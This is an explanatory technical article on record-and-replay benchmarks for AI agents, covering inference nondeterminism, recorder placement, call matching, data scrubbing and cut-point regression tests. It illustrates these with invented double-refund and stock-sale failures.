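# Replayable trace-based benchmarks for the failures of AI agents

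## Agents, traces and the problem of repeating a failure

A replayable trace-based benchmark is a set of tests for AI agents that developers build from records of earlier runs. An AI agent is a language model that surrounding code runs in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a database lookup or a payment, and the code carries out the request and returns the result. The model then either requests another tool or ends the run. When an agent makes a serious mistake, its developers want to reproduce it, make a change, and check that the mistake no longer occurs. Running the agent again on the same task often does not reproduce the mistake, so a replayable benchmark stores what the model and the tools returned in the original run and replays those responses during the test. Most systems that do this date from 2026, and most have been tested only by the people who built them, on small suites.

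### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, a clerk at an online shop refunds a customer $80 for a broken kettle at 13:58. At 14:02 the customer, unaware of the refund, asks the shop's AI agent for the money back. The order service keeps temporary copies of its records to save work, and its copy of this order dates from 13:50.

| Step | Boundary | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Customer's message about order 1042 | Request for `get_order(1042)` |
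| 2 | Tool call | `get_order(1042)` | Paid $80, refunded $0 (copy from 13:50) |
| 3 | Model call | Everything so far | Request for `issue_refund(1042, 80)` |
| 4 | Routing decision | Amount of $80, limit of $100 | Pay without human approval |
| 5 | Tool call | `issue_refund(1042, 80)` | Accepted |

The customer now has $160. The table is a short trace: the ordered record of one run, with its messages, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and metadata such as times and model versions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, call it a trajectory and treat it as one long sequence in order of time:

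$$\tau = (C_1, G_1, R_1, \ldots, G_K, R_K)$$

where $C_1$ is the opening prompt, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is what the environment returns, and $K$ is the number of steps. Each $G_k$ depends on everything to its left, so a small early difference can change the whole remainder of the run.

The harness is the code around the model. Here it supplies the prompt and the two tools, executes the calls, and applies the shop's rule that refunds above $100 go to a human. In a test it also collects the results. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of programming tasks with one harness and 34.9% with another.

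Each row of the table is a boundary, a point where a run can vary because the agent calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. The term comes from *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a replay system for agents. Step 4 is an `if` statement that tests a number from a model, so the branch it takes can change from run to run. A recorded response is the output of one boundary, stored with its input.

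The double payment is one failure. A failure mode is a kind of failure that recurs across tasks, and the mode here is acting on a stale tool result. An agent that books a seat from an outdated seating plan has the same failure mode.

### Why a second run goes differently

Suppose a developer repeats the customer's request the next morning. The old copy has expired, so `get_order` returns a refund of $80, and the model will most likely reply that the money is already on its way. The test passes even though the fault is still in the system. Perfectly reproducible model output would not help, because the input at step 3 has changed.

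Retries and routing can also hide the fault. If `get_order` times out and the harness tries again, the second call may arrive after the copy has expired. If the model adds $25 for postage, the refund exceeds the limit and goes to a human, who may notice the earlier payment. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent for testing car infotainment systems, uses six scenarios, each run five times under identical conditions, to measure how variation between runs grows with scenario length. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, and those with more than seven were less stable. Runs that reached a verdict on the same scenario agreed with one another. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error after using up their retries or allotted steps.

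That leaves the model. A language model computes a score $y_i$, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and at a setting of zero the software picks that token. Nothing is drawn at random, so the same prompt should give the same text.

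Hosted models can respond differently to the same prompt even when the temperature is zero and the random seed is fixed. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, under these settings in February 2025. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and ran every combination ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. With worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce the same text all ten times for any of them. On a set of logic puzzles, its answers matched across all ten runs for 99.6% of questions and its text matched for 36.8%. The gap between the share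 of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly in all ten runs was widest for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, at 75% versus 3%.

Longer outputs varied more, which is a problem for agents because their runs are long. But these were single questions without tools, and the models are now old. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents. They ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with two harnesses on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 traces in all. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. With one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average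 attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. The second figure is its pass^5, where pass^k is the share of tasks on which all *k* independent attempts succeed.

The differences may not show in the list of tools called. On the 19 tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents typically called the same tools in the same order but with different argument values. In the refund run, the agent would call `get_order` and then `issue_refund` every time, but refund a different amount.

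### How far reproducible inference has come

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. One good clue was that Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own hardware without speed optimizations. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A kernel, the routine that performs one such calculation on a graphics processor, often adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests the server is processing together. That number depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different text because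 other people's traffic has changed.

The laboratory requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero and received 80 distinct texts. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with default settings took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

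The two main open-source inference engines, SGLang and vLLM, have since taken up the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang within weeks. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* lists several dozen open models tested with its own mode, which also covers sampling above temperature zero if the seed is fixed. vLLM's mode is still in beta, and users have to switch it on. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that with SGLang's standard settings, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They also found that the engines' deterministic modes raised the delay per token to between 1.67 and 10.3 times the normal level, while their own method raised it to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. If others can reproduce the result for their method, determinism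 will add little delay, at least for people who run their own servers.

Users of a commercial service still do not control the batch size, the numerical precision or the processor, as *Dating the Model* (2026) points out. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds unannounced model updates and replaced kernels. Moving to a different engine can also change results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), one small model scored 74.07% on a mathematics benchmark under one engine and 78.62% under another. Prompts that look the same may also differ, for example when the system prompt contains the current date. *Dating the Model* studied such prompts and got identical outputs across runs once the date was held fixed.

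So developers can get reproducible inference from open-weight models if they enable it and keep the engine, hardware and prompt constant. But reproducible inference doesn't restore a database that has changed since the failure.

### What "deterministic" can mean

Benchmark authors use the word "deterministic" for three claims, which differ in strength and don't imply one another. The first is that the environment is fixed, so the same call to `get_order` always returns the same record. The second is that the scorer is fixed, so the same trace always receives the same verdict. The third is that the agent's output is fixed, so the same task always produces the same refund.

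In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) held the inputs, the record store and the grader fixed and let the agent vary. They ran 50 tasks five times each on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and places medical orders, and graded the results with ordinary code. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 cases the orders differed in the coded value, the dose or the substance measured. Yet on 22 of the 43 tasks the fixed scorer hid the variation by returning the same failing verdict five times. The researchers tested small, compressed models and do not claim that their rates generalize. They did not test at temperature zero because decoding without random sampling was exactly reproducible on their hardware.

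Getting the same verdict on every run is thus different from getting the same trace. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses two terms from high-performance computing for this distinction. External determinism means that runs reach the same final result, and internal determinism means that they take the same steps to get there.

Scorers that contain a language model can vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, had an LLM judge (a language model that grades traces) score the same stored runs three times. Across the three passes, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Repeating whole agent runs gave 1.21 and 0.70 for agents built on the same two models, so the judge contributed about as much noise as the agents did. Neither kind of repetition changed the ranking.

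Most replayable benchmarks fix only the environment and the scorer. Reports of identical agent output need checking, because the test setup may have produced it. Chawla and Koul, for example, measured perfect repeatability, but they state that the agents in their test suite use a scripted stand-in for the model, so the result is partly built in. Some uses don't require a repeatable model. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates variation inside the model from variation in the process around it, and argues that a controlled process can tolerate variation inside the model. For the shop, that would mean a payment system that rejects a second refund however the model words its request.

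### Replaying instead of rerunning

Software developers met this problem long before language models. Some bugs appear only when threads happen to run in a particular order, and disappear when someone looks for them. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones et al., 2017) describes rr, a debugger that records a program's execution and replays it on ordinary hardware. It logs the order in which threads ran and the results of operating-system calls that could vary, then feeds both back during replay, as *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains. The logs are large, and programs that do much work in parallel slow down badly. The tool is still in use. *OmniLink* (2026) uses it to record randomized tests of concurrent software, which makes it possible to step through a failure exactly as it happened.

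Web developers use a simpler version, in which a test that depends on an outside service saves the service's HTTP responses on its first run and reads them from a file afterwards. The test then works without a network and does not break when the service changes. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) applies much the same idea to agents, using a proxy that captures all their network traffic and later replays it with outside access cut off. In the paper's own evaluation, all 250 replays across five workloads were faithful to the record.

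Developers have more choice about what to replay with agents, because they may want to test the code, the model or the scorer. In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded response, and the harness runs without calling any model or tool. Cut-point replay runs chosen boundaries live with new code, such as a repaired `issue_refund`, and uses recorded responses for the rest. In tool-only replay, the model runs live but receives the recorded tool results, so a developer can test a newer model on the same stale order record. Rescoring applies a corrected scorer to the stored trace without running the agent again.

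| | Model calls | Tool calls | Harness code | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | Live | Live |
| Cut-point replay | Live where chosen | Live where chosen | Live | Live |
| Tool-only replay | Live | Recorded | Live | Live |
| Rescoring | Recorded | Recorded | Not run | Live |

Full replay can reproduce the double refund on every attempt because the model's mistake is part of the recording, so it cannot show whether a different model would have avoided the mistake. Tool-only replay can show this, but each run is one sample of what the model might do with that record, and a single correct refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse correctly on the next run.

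## Recording a run and replaying it

A replay can return only what a recorder stored, so developers must first choose where to put the recorder. It can sit on the network between the agent and outside services, at the connection to the model provider, or inside the agent's own code. In the refund run, each position would record what happens at some of the five boundaries and miss others.

### Where the recorder sits

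Mudasiru's proxy, agrepl, intercepts an agent's network traffic. A developer starts a recording by typing `agrepl record -- python agent.py`. The proxy decrypts the agent's web traffic using a certificate that the agent's machine must trust, then forwards it over a second encrypted connection. MockServer's *Inspect AI Agent Traffic* describes the same technique in another tool, which also relays streamed answers piece by piece so that the agent does not stall. Neither tool requires changes to the agent's code, and agrepl works with programs in Python, Node and Go.

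The proxy would capture both model calls in the refund run, and both tool calls if the harness reaches the order and payment services over the network. It would not capture the routing decision at step 4, which the harness makes internally. That seldom matters, because the harness runs again during replay and takes the same branch when it receives the same inputs. But the proxy misses any input that doesn't cross the network. Suppose the harness reads the $100 limit from a local file and someone lowers it to $50. The replay will then send the $80 refund to a human, even though the recorded responses haven't changed. Clocks, random numbers and tools that run on the same machine can also make a replay differ from the original run.

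Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder at the model provider's interface in cagent, a program for building and running agents. With the option `--record`, cagent forwards each request to the provider and saves the request and response in a readable text file called a cassette. With `--fake`, it answers requests from the cassette. The cassette holds the complete prompt as cagent sent it, so a developer can see what the model received. It holds a tool result only as text that cagent included in the next request to the model.

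Docker doesn't describe a stand-in for the tools. If a replay supplies only the model's responses, the harness runs the recorded call `issue_refund(1042, 80)` again and pays another $80, so such a test needs a dummy payment service. Read-only tools are safer to run again, but they can still make the replay fail. In Docker's example, an agent reviews a source file. If someone has edited the file since the recording, the next model request contains different text and may no longer match the cassette.

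Recorders inside the agent's code can cover more if developers mark the right places. In Chawla and Koul's Chronicle, they do this with one-line annotations. agentrr, a Python library still in alpha release, records model and tool calls, as well as every clock reading, random number and generated identifier that passes through its wrappers. During replay, it serves tool results from the log without running the tools, so replaying the refund run would not issue a refund. It writes each event to disk before the agent acts on it, so if the agent crashes, the log stops early but has no gaps. One of the library's example agents deliberately draws a random number without the wrapper, which makes its replay diverge.

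*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which makes the log the basis of the whole agent. The agent's code reacts to events in the log and adds new ones, and the runtime can rebuild the agent's state at any point by reading the log from the start. For this to work, the code must not read clocks or random numbers directly, and must reach models and tools only through the runtime. The runtime does not check these rules in advance, so a violation is found only when a replay or a branched run diverges. The paper's example run has 671 events, including 103 model calls. Two runs that took their model and tool responses from files shipped with the software produced identical logs.

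| Position | Captures | Misses | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Web requests and responses, including model calls and remote tools | Local tools, files, clocks, random numbers | Trust the proxy's certificate |
| Model provider's interface | Complete model requests and responses | Execution of tools | Turn on recording |
| Marked functions | Any marked call, including local tools and routing | Any unmarked call | Find and mark each call |

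The positions can complement one another. In Chronicle, a call the developer hasn't marked runs live during replay, and the check on recorded calls doesn't cover it. If the developer also cuts off network access, as agrepl does during replay, an unmarked call to an outside service fails visibly.

### What the record needs to contain

A description such as "looked up the order" cannot stand in for a tool during replay. The harness needs the returned data in its original form, so a usable record of step 2 in the refund run might look like this:

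```json
{
  "position": 2,
  "kind": "tool",
  "name": "get_order",
  "arguments": {"order_id": 1042},
  "output": {"paid": 80, "refunded": 0, "copied_at": "13:50"},
  "error": null,
  "tool_version": "orders-3.2",
  "started_at": "14:02:07"
}
```

The position preserves the order of calls, and a developer can use the version to check whether the tool has changed since the run. The error field is empty here, but it can hold the cause of a failure. If the first lookup had timed out and the harness had tried again, a record without the timeout would not show why there was a second lookup. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that Chronicle does not yet raise recorded exceptions again during replay, so it cannot fully replay failures that began with one.

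Records of model calls need other fields. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for returning a long-running agent to an earlier step. For each model call, the system stores the messages, the model's settings, the descriptions of the available tools, and the provider's response with its token counts. The tool descriptions are included because the model reads them, so a developer who rewords the description of `issue_refund` may change the agent's behaviour without editing the prompt.

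*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for recording both the sampling settings that the developer requested and those that the software actually sent. These can differ, for example when a library drops an option that the provider does not support. The paper also calls for the record to identify the parser (the code that turns the model's text into a tool call), the rule for ending the run and the state of the environment.

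The environment's state matters most when tools modify it. Suppose an agent saves a file and later runs a program that reads it. If the replay returns the recorded message "file saved" without saving the file, the program will fail when it runs live. AgentRewind avoids this by taking a snapshot of the agent's working files before and after each call. When it returns to an earlier step, it serves the recorded responses up to that step and restores the files from the matching snapshot. Databases and payment services outside the working directory would need their own snapshots.

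### Why monitoring traces often fall short

Many companies already collect traces of their agents to find slow operations and control costs, but these traces often lack the data needed to replay a run. According to Cloudflare's documentation for agent tracing, the Think and `wrapAISDK()` integrations store no messages or tool payloads by default, while Flue stores both. A default trace from Think would show that the shop's agent called `get_order` and then `issue_refund`, and how long each call took. It would not show that the order record listed the earlier refund as $0, so nobody could replay the run or see from the trace why the agent paid twice.

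Developers can turn on payload storage, but Cloudflare may still truncate long messages and tool results. It keeps traces for three days on the free plan and seven on the paid one. An accountant who noticed the second refund at the end of the month would be too late to retrieve the trace, unless the shop had exported it. According to Cloudflare's documentation, traces are not a complete record of a conversation. These choices are reasonable for monitoring, because payloads cost money to store and may contain customers' personal data.

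Cloudflare also offers "Session replay", which displays the recorded conversation for someone to read and runs no code. The word "replay" is used in several ways. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, distinguishes between giving recorded inputs to a live model and reconstructing a run from stored responses. It claims determinism only where stored model responses replace the model. A second paper on the system, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), lists five replay modes, three of which run nothing. One of those three, "exact", reports whether the run had a locked environment and a seed on every call. Developers who want to test code need "mocked" mode, which reruns the original command with stored responses.

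Common formats would make it easier to turn traces into tests. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines formats for monitoring data, is developing one for AI. Here a trace consists of spans, each describing one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* name the fields of a model call and specify which ones a tool must fill in.

| Requirement | Fields for a model call |
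|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required where applicable | Error type, requested model, random seed, conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Temperature, other sampling settings, model that responded, reason for stopping, token counts |
| Opt-in | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

So a trace can follow the conventions and still contain none of the text that a replay needs. The conventions let recording tools shorten messages and advise against storing tool definitions by default, because the definitions can be large. They do, however, have separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`, which helps explain why a rerun differs. If a recording tool includes the input messages, it must keep them in the order they were sent to the model and follow a published structure. This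 could let a replay tool read traces from many agents without a separate converter for each.

The format is not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 reorganized chat histories because the earlier design, with one event per message, produced too much data in long conversations. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and external tools. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old field names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in the same company can label the same information differently. The project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

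### Answering a call from the record

During replay, the harness runs as usual until it reaches a boundary. Instead of contacting the model or the tool, it then hands the call to a function that searches the record. The function turns the call into a key, counts how often that key has come up, and returns the matching response:

```
served = {}

function answer(call):
    k = hash(sorted_json(normalise(call)))
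    n = served.get(k, 0) + 1
    served[k] = n

    if n <= length(record[k]):
        response = record[k][n]
        if response.error:
            raise response.error
        return response.output

    # replay miss: no nth response for this key
    if policy == "stop":
        raise ReplayMiss(call)
    if policy == "error":
        return tool_error("no recorded response")
    if policy == "live":
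        mark_run("contains live calls")
        return send(call)
```

The first line of the function writes the call's fields in a fixed order, because two programs may list the same arguments in different orders. The function then applies a hash, a calculation that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Even a small change in the text gives a different fingerprint.

The fields in a key determine which changes cause a miss. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)* documents an orchestrator, a program that divides a job into tasks for agents. The orchestrator's key for a model call combines the model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum output length. If a prompt was recorded at a temperature of 0.7 and is replayed at 0, the lookup fails, as it should, because the model might have answered differently at 0. The key once contained only the model and prompt.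 Adding the other fields made all earlier recordings unusable under strict replay, so users had to make new ones. Nakajima's key for a model call includes the tool definitions and the required output format, so editing a tool description also causes a miss.

The counter handles repeated calls. For example, the shop's agent might look up the order at 14:02 and again ten minutes later. The calls are identical, but the first response shows no refund and the second shows an $80 refund. A simple cache with one response per key would return the first response twice, so the replayed agent would never receive the response with the refund. Bernstein returns the first response to the first call and the second response to the second, and it treats a third identical call as a miss.

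A replay should also report recorded responses that the code never requested. If new code looks up the order once instead of twice, every lookup succeeds, but one response is left over and the run no longer matches the record. Chronicle catches this by checking how often the code crosses each boundary.

Developers disagree about how much the order of calls should matter. agentrr checks a call's position, then its content, and stops at the first mismatch. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging multi-agent systems, also requires both to match before it returns a recorded result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives an example that counts against strict ordering. An agent reads a submission and then a policy. After a change to its prompt, it reads the policy first, which makes no difference to the result. A replay that returns responses in a fixed sequence gives the agent the wrong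 document, and the test fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's work. Checking the content of each call would prevent the mix-up, but a replay that also requires the order to match would still stop.

The paper therefore matches calls by their parameters, whatever their order. This works well for two reads, but it could hide a serious fault in the refund. If new code paid the customer before looking up the order, both calls would still find their recorded responses. Chawla and Koul describe the same weakness in Chronicle, which counts calls by name, and suggest adding a hash over the whole sequence. A developer who uses parameter matching can instead write a separate check that the lookup comes before the payment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* uses a simulator when one action changes what a later call should return, for example when an agent restarts a network device and then reads its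 status.

When a call has no match in the recording, stopping the replay is the safest policy. Bernstein does this by default and names the missing call, so a developer can decide whether the code is wrong or the recording is out of date. Returning an error to the agent keeps the run going, but the agent then has to deal with a failure that did not occur in the original run. It might try again or apologize to the customer, and the test would then measure how it handles errors.

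Making live calls during replay is convenient when developers want to extend a recording. The "update" mode in Node.js's HTTP snapshot tool serves stored responses and records any request without a match. ActiveGraph makes fresh calls by default when it loads a run with an edited prompt, and it has a strict mode for checking that a run reproduces. Live calls are dangerous for tools such as `issue_refund`. They also mix old and new data, so the agent might combine yesterday's order record with today's account balance. Bernstein allows live calls only if the user sets an option, and it logs a warning each time. *Replayable Financial Agents* leaves the choice to the experimenter but requires an explicit rule.

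### A timestamp that breaks the match

Suppose the shop's harness adds a field called `as_of` to each order lookup, to get the order as it stood at a given time. The harness fills in the field from the computer's clock. A developer records the failure on 14 September and replays it the next morning.

| | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | 1042 | 1042 |
| `as_of` | 14 September, 14:02:07 | 15 September, 09:30:41 |
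| Key with all fields | A | B, so a miss |
| Key without `as_of` | C | C, so a match |

When the key includes every field, the replay stops at step 2 every time, even though neither the agent nor the harness has changed. With `as_of` removed from the key, the lookup returns the stale order and the run continues to the double refund.

But the test can no longer detect errors in `as_of`. If a later edit makes the harness send yesterday's date, the real order service will return yesterday's version of the order, from before any refund. The agent may then pay twice again, while the replay serves the recorded response and reports no problem. Removing the field also gives different calls the same key. If the agent looks up the order as it stands today and as it stood last week, only the sequence of the two lookups distinguishes them.

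A narrower rule would keep some of the information by replacing the time with its offset from the start of the run, rounded to the minute. A lookup seven seconds into the run then gets the same key on any day, and a lookup that asks for yesterday's order misses. Alternatively, the recorder could control the clock. During replay, agentrr returns the recorded clock readings in order, so the harness would write 14:02:07 again and the full key would match. This works only if the harness reads the time through agentrr's wrapper.

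Identifiers need similar treatment. Docker notes that OpenAI creates random identifiers for tool calls on each request, and that cagent normalizes them before matching. Deleting them would be risky because they link each tool result to the call that produced it. Replacing them with labels such as "call 1" and "call 2" removes the randomness and keeps the links.

A replay tool that ignores too much of each request can return the wrong response. *Server replay with POST*, a question on the forum of the general-purpose web proxy mitmproxy, describes an example. A user had set mitmproxy to ignore the content of requests and to keep responses available after serving them. Every POST request to the same address then received the first stored response. Calls to a language model are usually POST requests to one address, so an agent replayed with these settings could receive its first model response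 repeatedly.

Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model and then trying a hundred versions of an agent's configuration against that recording. This can test changes to the harness, but if a new version changes the model's instructions, a strict match fails and a loose match returns an answer the model gave to the old instructions. Docker advises making a new recording when the instructions change significantly.

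### What agrepl's test measured

Mudasiru reports that agrepl's 250 replays had a fidelity of 1.0 and reduced the median time per step by 98.3%. The paper's abstract does not define fidelity, but agrepl's README uses the word for serving captured interactions back. If the paper means the same thing, a score of 1.0 means that the replays received what the recorder had stored.

A replay tool has to reproduce its recordings to be useful, but this is a limited test. It compares each replay with its own recording, so it cannot measure how often a recording leaves out the real cause of a failure. The 250 replays average 50 per workload, and a stored response that has matched a request once will normally match it again, so the variety of the five workloads matters more than the number of replays. So far, only the tool's author has reported results.

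At a reduction of 98.3%, a two-second step takes 34 milliseconds, because the harness reads a stored answer instead of waiting for a model or a web service. agrepl still reruns the original command, so any slow calculation in the agent's own code remains slow. The README's description of replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution" applies only to the outside calls.

A fidelity score also depends on what the tester compares. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined archived failures from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Under a strict comparison, the method of reconstructing a run made a difference in 26 cases. When the paper compared only the final database and the benchmark's check results, four discrepancies remained and one case had no measurement. The paper does not recommend the looser comparison. Continuing runs from the reconstructed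 states revealed relationships in the data that the original checks had left out. Similarly, two runs of the shop's agent could end with the same order record even though one left a second payment in a queue.

agrepl's own comparison tool has to make such a choice for the technical headers of web responses. It sorts differences between them into meaningful changes and noise. A new date in a header is usually noise, unless the harness uses it to decide whether an order record is fresh.

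### State, streams and parallel calls

A recorded response can replace a call only if the result depends on the recorded input alone. Chawla and Koul state this condition for Chronicle and name clocks and databases as exceptions. If `check_refund(1042)` reads the current time internally, the record contains the order number and the answer but not the time. Full replay still works because it returns the stored answer. But if the developer runs the function live to test a repair, it reads the new time and may return a different answer.

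The model provider can also hold hidden state. Some services shorten a long conversation before the model reads it, which is called compaction. The recorder then has the messages that the harness sent but not the text that the model received. For deterministic runs, Bernstein asks the provider to turn compaction off, and it logs any change that the provider reports. If a provider doesn't report changes, Bernstein logs that it cannot observe them, so that a reader does not take an empty log to mean that nothing changed.

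Replay can also lose the timing of a streamed answer. Models usually send their answers a few words at a time, and some harnesses act before the answer is complete, for instance by starting a tool as soon as its arguments arrive. Chronicle stores only the assembled answer, and the first version of agentrr does not replay the individual pieces, so neither can reproduce a fault that depends on timing, such as a payment that starts just before the connection breaks.

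Parallel calls complicate both recording and matching. If an agent looks up an order and a customer account at the same time, either response may arrive first. A replay that requires the recorded order can fail just because the operating system scheduled the calls differently. Matching by content avoids that problem for two harmless reads, but it does not help if the order of arrival caused the original failure, because the replay then has to reproduce that order. Chronicle does not capture concurrent tool calls, and agentrr supports only agents that do one thing at a time in a single process. These are serious restrictions, because many current agents make parallel calls or hand work to other agents.

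### Removing secrets and personal data

A complete recording of the refund run contains the customer's messages and order history, and perhaps the shop's access keys. People also tend to share recordings. Docker suggests that users send cassettes to a support team to report a problem, and agrepl has a command for sharing runs with colleagues. When developers keep recordings with their test code, everyone who can read the code can also read the recordings.

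Docker removes sensitive headers, including those that carry access keys, and says this makes cassettes safe to store with the code. Removing them protects the keys, but the request body still contains any names and addresses from the conversation and any password that a tool returned. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data. Developers therefore need to remove sensitive data from messages, tool arguments and results as well, preferably before the recorder writes anything to disk. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle does this at recording time and keeps the structure that the tests rely on.

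Carelessly removing sensitive data from a record can stop a replayed call from matching the recorded one. If the record contains `refund_to("[email]")` and the replayed harness calls `refund_to("ana@example.com")`, the keys differ. The recorder and the replay have to apply the same replacement before they compute the key, or the developer has to use the replacement throughout the test, including in the customer's opening message.

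The replacement can also erase the failure. Suppose an agent sends Ana's refund to Ben. If the recorder turns both email addresses into `[email]`, the payment appears to go to the right person, and a check on the recipient passes. Consistent substitutes such as `customer-1@example.com` and `customer-2@example.com` hide both identities but keep the two customers distinct. They also have the format of email addresses, so a tool that validates its input will accept them. Dates, amounts and account numbers need the same care, because the stale order record is recognizable only from its time and refund total.

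## Turning a recorded failure into a regression test

A full replay of the refund run always ends in the double payment, even after a developer has repaired `issue_refund`, because the replay returns the tool's recorded response without running the tool. To test the repair, the developer has to run the new code on the request that caused the failure. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle for this purpose. It uses cut-point replay to turn a past failure into a regression test, which developers run after each change to check that the old fault has not come back.

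### Choosing what runs live

Chronicle records a crossing each time the agent runs a function that a developer has marked with `@boundary`. It numbers each function's crossings separately, so an agent that calls its model, places an order and calls the model again produces `agent[1]`, `place_order[1]` and `agent[2]`.

To set up a test, the developer lists any combination of crossings to run live. At every other crossing, Chronicle returns the stored output with the same name and number. Its count check raises an error if the new code reaches one of these recorded boundaries more or fewer times than the original run did, perhaps because someone removed a retry. Without this check, a test could keep passing after the code had stopped performing many of the original run's steps.

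### A sale of 1,000 shares

In their conference talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) demonstrate the method on an agent connected to a stockbroker. They devised the scenario themselves and do not present it as a documented loss. A user asks the agent to sell about $1,000 of Acme stock, which at $190 a share is about five shares. Instead, the model copies 1000 into the order's quantity field, and the broker sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The broker's service returns a success code in 30 milliseconds, and no alert goes off because 1,000 is a valid quantity.

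The developer starts from the sale and works backwards through the trace. `place_order` received a quantity of 1000, which was already in the output of `agent[1]`, so the model made the mistake and the tool carried it out. The developer cannot guarantee that the model will never do this again, so they change the tool to block any order worth more than a set amount.

| Crossing | What happened in the recorded run | Source during the test |
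|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | The model turned the request into an order for 1,000 shares | Record |
| `place_order[1]` | The tool sold 1,000 shares at $190 | Live, with the repaired code |
| `agent[2]` | The model wrote a reply to the user | Live |

The test in the demonstration makes four checks. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
run = replay("acme_trade.json",
             live=["place_order[1]", "agent[2]"])

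order = run.output("place_order[1]")
assert order.blocked
assert order.shares_sold == 0
assert run.source("agent[1]") == "record"
assert run.source("place_order[1]") == "live"
```

The last two lines check the set-up. If the planning model ran live by accident and correctly ordered five shares, the tool would have nothing to block, and the test would fail even though the repair was sound. Serving `agent[1]` from the record means the tool receives the bad order every time.

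The developer should run the test on the faulty code at least once to see it fail. If the test uses a real broker connection, that run would sell another 1,000 shares. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for live tools that can do damage.

### Why recording every boundary is not enough

Chawla and Koul compared the cut-point test with one that makes the same assertion but takes every boundary from the record. They ran both on the original tool, the repaired tool, and a harmlessly reworded version of the repaired tool.

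| Version of `place_order` | Effect on the recorded order | Cut-point test | Every boundary recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sells 1,000 shares | Fails | Fails |
| Repaired | Blocks the order | Passes | Fails |
| Repaired and reworded | Blocks the order | Passes | Fails |

The fully recorded test always receives the stored result, a sale of 1,000 shares, so its verdict stays the same whether a developer repairs the tool, breaks it further or deletes its contents. Changing the assertion to expect a sale would only make the test pass in all three cases. Full replay is still useful for testing the harness code between boundaries, such as the code that extracts a tool call from the model's text.

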